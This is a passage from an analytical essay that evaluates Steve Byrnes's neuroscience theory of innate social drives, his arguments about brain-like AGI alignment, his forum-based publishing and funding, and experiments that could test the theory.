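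Some kinds of learning don't need reward. A language model that has only learned to predict text can write a passionate defence of justice. Byrnes replies that this imitation is "profoundly different" from human imitation and from anything else in biology. Writing a defence of justice also isn't the same as wanting justice. But mice can form habits without reward, so the brain doesn't need reward for everything it learns to do.

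Byrnes's argument from rodents is his only one based on experiments. Researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus for parenting and company as well as for aggression, and Byrnes fully expects the same to be true of humans. The experiments support a causal role for these cells in some social behaviour, which is good evidence against the view that the hypothalamus produces only selfish urges. They don't show that the cells are the source of every social desire, and they haven't tested ideals such as justice. Extending the findings to people is reasonable for parenting, since all mammals feed their young, but mostly a guess for political ideals.

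Byrnes's remaining argument relies on Hume's law, the principle that no set of statements about what is the case implies a statement about what ought to be. He argues that a cortex without innate drives could only predict what its senses will detect, so it would contain only "is" and no "ought". He acknowledges that not everyone accepts Hume's law. The law isn't neuroscience, and it doesn't quite fit the question, because it is about logical implication and Byrnes needs a claim about what causes desires. For example, a hormone can make an animal care for its young without the animal deducing anything.

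Hume's separate view that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act would fit better. Even then, the premise that the cortex only learns to predict is empirical, and it rests on the disputed hypothesis that the cortex learns from scratch.

Byrnes also asks why the hunger striker cares about freedom and not about ironing the wrinkles out of banknotes. If she says that freedom leads to something else, he can ask why she cares about that. He concludes that the questions have to end at something that simply feels good or bad, and that this feeling must come from an innate drive. The first claim is convincing, but the questions could end at a learned value, such as loyalty to her friends, and the argument was supposed to show whether that value came from innate drives.

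He still needs to say which innate drive makes someone go on hunger strike for freedom. He says he has a complicated answer, and he briefly explains why the desire for freedom can override hunger. To commit to the strike in advance, the hunger striker has to think about herself. People strongly associate such thoughts with how they look to others, which brings in social drives such as pride. He has revised his discussion of this example three times since October 2025.

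Together, the arguments make it likely that innate circuits contribute to people's desire for company and their care for children. They give little support to the claim of "no exceptions". Studies of people with damage to the hypothalamus might help test Byrnes's theory. If the damage destroyed the circuits behind social reward, the theory implies that these people would gradually lose interest in their friends while still understanding what friendship is. Such damage also disrupts hormones and sleep, so clear cases would be rare.

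His conclusion about AI depends less on anatomy than this suggests. He argues that programmers who copy the brain's learning algorithm won't automatically get an AGI that cares about people. They could leave out the innate source of kindness even if it were in the cortex. The argument would be weakened much more if ordinary rewards such as food and comfort, together with a good upbringing, were enough to make a child care about others, because an AGI might then learn to care in the same way. Evidence about sociopaths is therefore more relevant than the location of a cell group in mice.

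### When a possible mechanism is enough

Theorists can reply that they don't have to prove every step, because neuroscience gives them hypotheses to investigate. Poldrack defends even reverse inference as a tool for discovery. Asterisk describes Byrnes's account as a "remarkable synthesis" of the neuroscience literature, and a synthesis can be useful before anyone has tested all of it.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes adds an existence proof. He argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs probably can too, and that if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever researchers do.

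A possible mechanism is enough to support some conclusions but not others. It can refute a claim that something is impossible, and it can justify a research project or a warning. A 33% chance that a certain kind of AGI will be indifferent to people would be alarming, but the same chance that a design will make an AGI kind would be far too low to justify building it. Evidence this uncertain can therefore support Byrnes's warning without supporting a plan to copy human social drives.

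Frightening mechanisms don't all deserve the same attention. Somebody can usually think of a mechanism with the opposite effect, such as an AGI learning concern for people from human writing. A warning needs some reason to think the dangerous mechanism is at least as likely as the reassuring one.

The existence proof also depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently human-like". People have social drives, but they also have long childhoods, abilities similar to those of their neighbours, and no way to copy themselves. Until researchers know which of these matter, they can't tell whether an AGI is similar enough. Finding out requires the stronger evidence that the existence proof was meant to make unnecessary.

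Researchers can often avoid the problem by testing the hypothesis directly on current AI systems. The experiments on whether o3 follows its grader would be just as informative if dopamine had nothing to do with reward. Nobody can run such tests on brain-like AGI because it doesn't exist yet. Arguments about it therefore rely much more on neuroscience, and their last step is the hardest to check.

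### A checklist for readers

1. Which step does the experiment test, and which steps does the writer assume?
2. How many animals or people took part, how large was the effect, and has another laboratory found it?
3. Did the researchers choose their analysis before they saw the data?
4. What result would a rival theory have predicted?
5. If the evidence is activity in a brain area, how often is that area active for other reasons?
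6. If the writer says what people really value, how did she decide which of their desires count?
7. Does the conclusion need the mechanism to be real, or only possible?
8. Would the conclusion about AI change if the finding turned out to be false? If it wouldn't, the neuroscience is only an illustration.

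## Research on brain reward and AI values outside universities

Byrnes and the shard theorists have published most of their work as forum posts, with no peer review and no brain experiments of their own. Neuroscientists are most likely to notice its mistakes, but those who read only journals could easily miss it.

### How the theorists started

Byrnes has a doctorate in physics from Berkeley and worked from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory. In Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, a podcast interview, he describes AGI safety as a hobby he took up in 2018 or 2019, after finishing an earlier one, a blog about cold fusion. He read the papers of cold fusion's supporters, wrote 29 posts over four years and concluded that mainstream physicists were right to reject it.

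Around 2019, Byrnes heard Jeff Hawkins claim on a podcast that the cortex is one big, fairly uniform learning algorithm. Nobody else in AGI safety seemed to be asking whether this was true or what would follow from it, so he began teaching himself neuroscience. He told Shapira that he would take on anybody in a neuroscience quiz, but would probably lose because his answers would be "wrong according to the textbooks, but correct according to me".

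A grant let him do this full time from 2021. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of 2025, he thanks the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the Astera Institute, McCaleb's nonprofit foundation in California, for supporting his research since August 2022.

Shard theory began as a collaboration between Pope, then a doctoral student, and Turner, then a postdoctoral researcher. Turner later supervised newcomers to alignment research through the ML Alignment Theory Scholars mentoring programme. The work moved towards experiments on trained networks, such as the network that searched a maze for cheese.

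*Theoretical Neuroscience For Alignment Theory* (Berg, 2021), an essay on Byrnes's ideas, came out of an earlier round of the same programme, under the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. It suggested that researchers copy the brain's algorithms for understanding what other people think and for sharing their feelings. Hubinger objected in the comments that an AI system would probably learn to understand people anyway, because it needs to predict them. He thought the brain might teach researchers something about sharing people's feelings, which doesn't improve the system's predictions. Byrnes strongly agreed.

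### Publishing on forums

Byrnes posts mainly on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers can comment publicly. He revises old chapters of his series on brain-like AGI and lists the changes at the bottom. He also uses his forum profile to invite anonymous feedback.

He can work quickly this way. After reading a new book on nature and nurture over the winter holidays, he spent a week in January 2025 thinking about heritability and wrote a long post about it. That year he also published three posts on the neuroscience of social and sexual drives, a reply to a book chapter by Sutton and Silver, and several posts on reward functions. Few academics could cover genetics, neuroscience and reinforcement learning in one year without coauthors from each field.

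The format also has drawbacks. *Intro to brain like AGI safety series just finished*, his announcement of the original series, compares its length to a 300-page book. Several people told him they wanted to cite the series but couldn't or wouldn't put forum posts in a bibliography. So in 2025 he put a 200-page PDF of it on a preprint server, and Chen and Macosko cite that version.

Byrnes says he now finds neuroscience much easier than alignment research. Questions about the brain have answers, and other people have usually already collected a lot of evidence about them, whereas brain-like AGI doesn't exist yet and the alignment problem may have no solution. He compares his neuroscience work in 2024 to zipping down a street and his alignment work in 2025 to wading through waist-deep mud. He plans to keep working mainly on alignment in 2026, so somebody else will have to do most of the neuroscience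 he has left unfinished.

### Astera's new programmes

When Byrnes appeared on the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, in the episode *BI 151 Steve Byrnes*, he was Astera's only full-time safety researcher. He estimated that 100 to 200 people worldwide worked full time on AGI safety, and placed himself on the "very neurosciencey side" of the field.

Astera has since announced much larger projects. In December 2025, it hired Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist known for her work on how the brain recognises faces, to lead a neuroscience programme with more than $600 million over the next decade (Astera, 2025). In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) then committed more than $1 billion over the same period to research on brain-inspired AGI. George came from Google DeepMind to lead this research.

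Neither programme is mainly about reward. Astera's *Understanding and engineering consciousness* lists the neuroscience programme's subjects as the brain's model of physical objects, thought, the self, the wiring of the brain, and tools for reading and changing experience. It mentions motivation only in a question about how the self acquires it. The planned atlas of brain regions and their connections could help test Byrnes's account, but so far Astera has described its plans in more detail than any results.

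The arrangement also creates a conflict. McCaleb wants George's team to develop "safe, efficient and aligned AGI", but Byrnes, whose salary comes from the same foundation, argues that nobody yet knows what reward function would make such a system care about people. Astera promises to share the neuroscience programme's results, data and code as they come, while Byrnes withholds many of his opinions about dopamine for safety reasons. He may be able to influence George's team from inside the organisation, but the same donor funds both the team and his warnings about its work. On the podcast, Byrnes said he was speaking for himself and not for Astera.

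### Marblestone's support

Byrnes's best-known supporter is Adam Marblestone, who used to work on DeepMind's neuroscience team and now runs Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up scientific projects. He wrote the favourable essay in Asterisk and had held a similar view since 2016, when he, Greg Wayne and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording published a paper on combining neuroscience with deep learning.

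On 30 December 2025, Marblestone brought the account to a much larger audience in Patel's *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had said on the same podcast that he knew of no good theory of how evolution encodes high-level desires. Marblestone thinks Byrnes has one. As an example of such a desire, he imagined feeling ashamed if Yann LeCun heard the episode and was annoyed at a poor description of his work, even though the genome contains nothing about LeCun or podcasts.

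Despite this enthusiasm, he is cautious about the evidence. In Asterisk, he calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and warns that testing it without a better map of the brain would be "something of a fishing expedition". He told Patel that it was "very speculative". He also suggested that universities haven't taken up the theory because a professor would struggle to name the exact next experiment, the resulting paper or the part a graduate student could do.

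This is a plausible explanation for the lack of academic interest, and it doesn't require neuroscientists to have read the theory and rejected it. But it is also a problem with the theory, because a theory that suggests no obvious experiment is hard to disprove.

Marblestone isn't an entirely independent judge, because Byrnes lists him among the collaborators and test-readers who help with his drafts. A listener with a background in psychiatry and neuroscience said that parts of the account aren't new. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp had already described seven innate emotional systems that mammals share, including ones for care, play and fear, and the neuropsychologist Mark Solms has built a theory of the mind on them. If the listener is right, some specialists could already judge at least Byrnes's list of innate drives.

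### Responses from neuroscientists

Chen and Macosko have made the most direct use of Byrnes's work, in their preprint on cell types. They run laboratories at the Broad Institute and are funded partly by the US National Institutes of Health.

The support between their preprint and Marblestone's essay is rather circular. Marblestone cites a 2023 cell atlas from Chen's team as evidence for Byrnes's account, while Chen and Macosko use that account to interpret such atlases, and thank both Byrnes and Marblestone. The atlas data don't depend on the theory, but the people interpreting them have talked to each other.

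Chen and Macosko also explain existing data and don't test whether thought assessors exist. No peer-reviewed experiment seems to have tested this either, and detailed criticism in journals also seems rare. The dopamine studies by Costa's and Greenstreet's teams are relevant to the theory, but both teams were investigating other questions.

Interviewers have mostly questioned Byrnes about AI. Shapira said he agreed with almost everything Byrnes had written. Paul Middlebrooks, the host of Brain Inspired, was more sceptical, but his early objections were about forecasting, not Byrnes's claims about the brain. He complained that nearly every sentence in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* began with "if", so the whole story soon had almost no chance of being true. Byrnes reasonably replied that there are many different ways for AGI to become very important. For example, a trillion AIs of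 roughly human ability would change the world even if none was superintelligent.

Byrnes's long online argument with Kording was about a paper on how far AI will change the economy, not about the brain. Kording had written the paper with the economist Ioana Marinescu. Byrnes reports that he doesn't seem to have changed Kording's mind.

### Which criticisms changed a claim

The clearest recent case of criticism changing Byrnes's work came from his colleague Seth Herd, who found what Byrnes calls a "critical mistake" in an early draft of the two posts on social drives. Byrnes rethought and rewrote both. He doesn't explain the mistake in his review, and readers can't compare the two versions because Herd caught it before publication.

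Herd works with Byrnes, so the reader's comment about step-by-step supervision is a better example of outside criticism. It led Byrnes to rewrite part of his argument against behaviorist rewards. He also stopped describing the cortex as a "blank slate" and switched to "learning from scratch" after finding that the old term gave readers the wrong idea.

A 2025 argument with Eli Sennesh, a neuroscientist and friend of Byrnes's, had less effect. They disagreed about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all, which is the first assumption in Byrnes's account. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* still calls human brains "RL agents" in the relevant sense, though Byrnes guesses that dozens of other schools of thought have their own complaints about the term. In the comments on the essay, he shared his notes on the dispute and warned that Sennesh might not endorse them.

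Byrnes may be right that much of the disagreement is about definitions, and he shouldn't drop a claim just because one neuroscientist disagrees with it. But a journal editor could have asked Sennesh to write his own objections and Byrnes to answer each one, whereas most readers on the forum will see only Byrnes's version.

Peer review has limits too. The underpowered studies that Button's team counted had all passed it, and a referee who knows dopamine well may know little about AI. Still, a referee might have caught the errors in anatomy that Byrnes later warned readers about. His cold fusion blog suggests that he is willing to conclude that the experts were right. But he could read decades of arguments from specialists on both sides of cold fusion, while hardly any specialist has written about thought assessors.

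Forum publishing seems to work well for producing hypotheses but poorly for deciding which are true. Byrnes can read widely, connect findings from separate fields and correct himself within days, but he has no laboratory, and comments cannot replace experiments. He describes his work on social instincts as "armchair hypothesizing".

### What a laboratory could test

Byrnes would like specialists to check his work. His list of open problems for other researchers includes "Is Steve full of crap when he talks about neuroscience?", which he rates at four stars for importance. *Excerpts from my neuroscience to-do list* also offers smaller questions that people could work on as a hobby, although he doesn't expect anything to come of it.

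Marblestone's conversation with Patel outlines a more direct test. He suggests that some neurons in the hypothalamus are active when an animal flinches, and that others, perhaps in the amygdala, learn to predict the flinch up to a few seconds earlier. A laboratory could repeatedly play mice a sound just before a dark object rushes towards them, and record both groups of neurons. Over time, the neurons that predict the flinch should start to respond to the sound.

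Most theories of how animals learn fear would predict something similar, so the important step is to find out what trains the predictor. The experimenters could silence the hypothalamic neurons whenever the object appears, then later leave them active and play the sound alone. If activity in those neurons provides the training signal, the predictor should have learned little, despite many pairings of the sound and the object. If the predictor responds normally, it must have learned from something else.

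Both sides would have to agree in advance on where to look for thought assessors, or a defender could answer any failure by naming another part of the brain. Marblestone mentioned the amygdala and the cortex on the podcast, but wrote in Asterisk that Byrnes expects thought assessors mainly in the extended striatum (the striatum and related regions).

Marblestone also proposes comparing the innate circuits of related species with different social instincts. Voles would be a good choice because prairie voles, unlike meadow voles, usually form lasting pairs. If Byrnes is right, the two species should differ in particular cell groups in the hypothalamus or brainstem that affect how rewarding a partner is. Researchers could raise some prairie voles with meadow vole parents to check whether the difference comes from upbringing.

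Finding an extra group of cells wouldn't be enough, since those cells might only control mating movements. The experimenters would also need to silence them in prairie voles and see whether the animals stop working to reach their partners while still working for food. A laboratory that already keeps voles could start without waiting for the huge brain-mapping projects that Marblestone thinks a full test of the theory would need.
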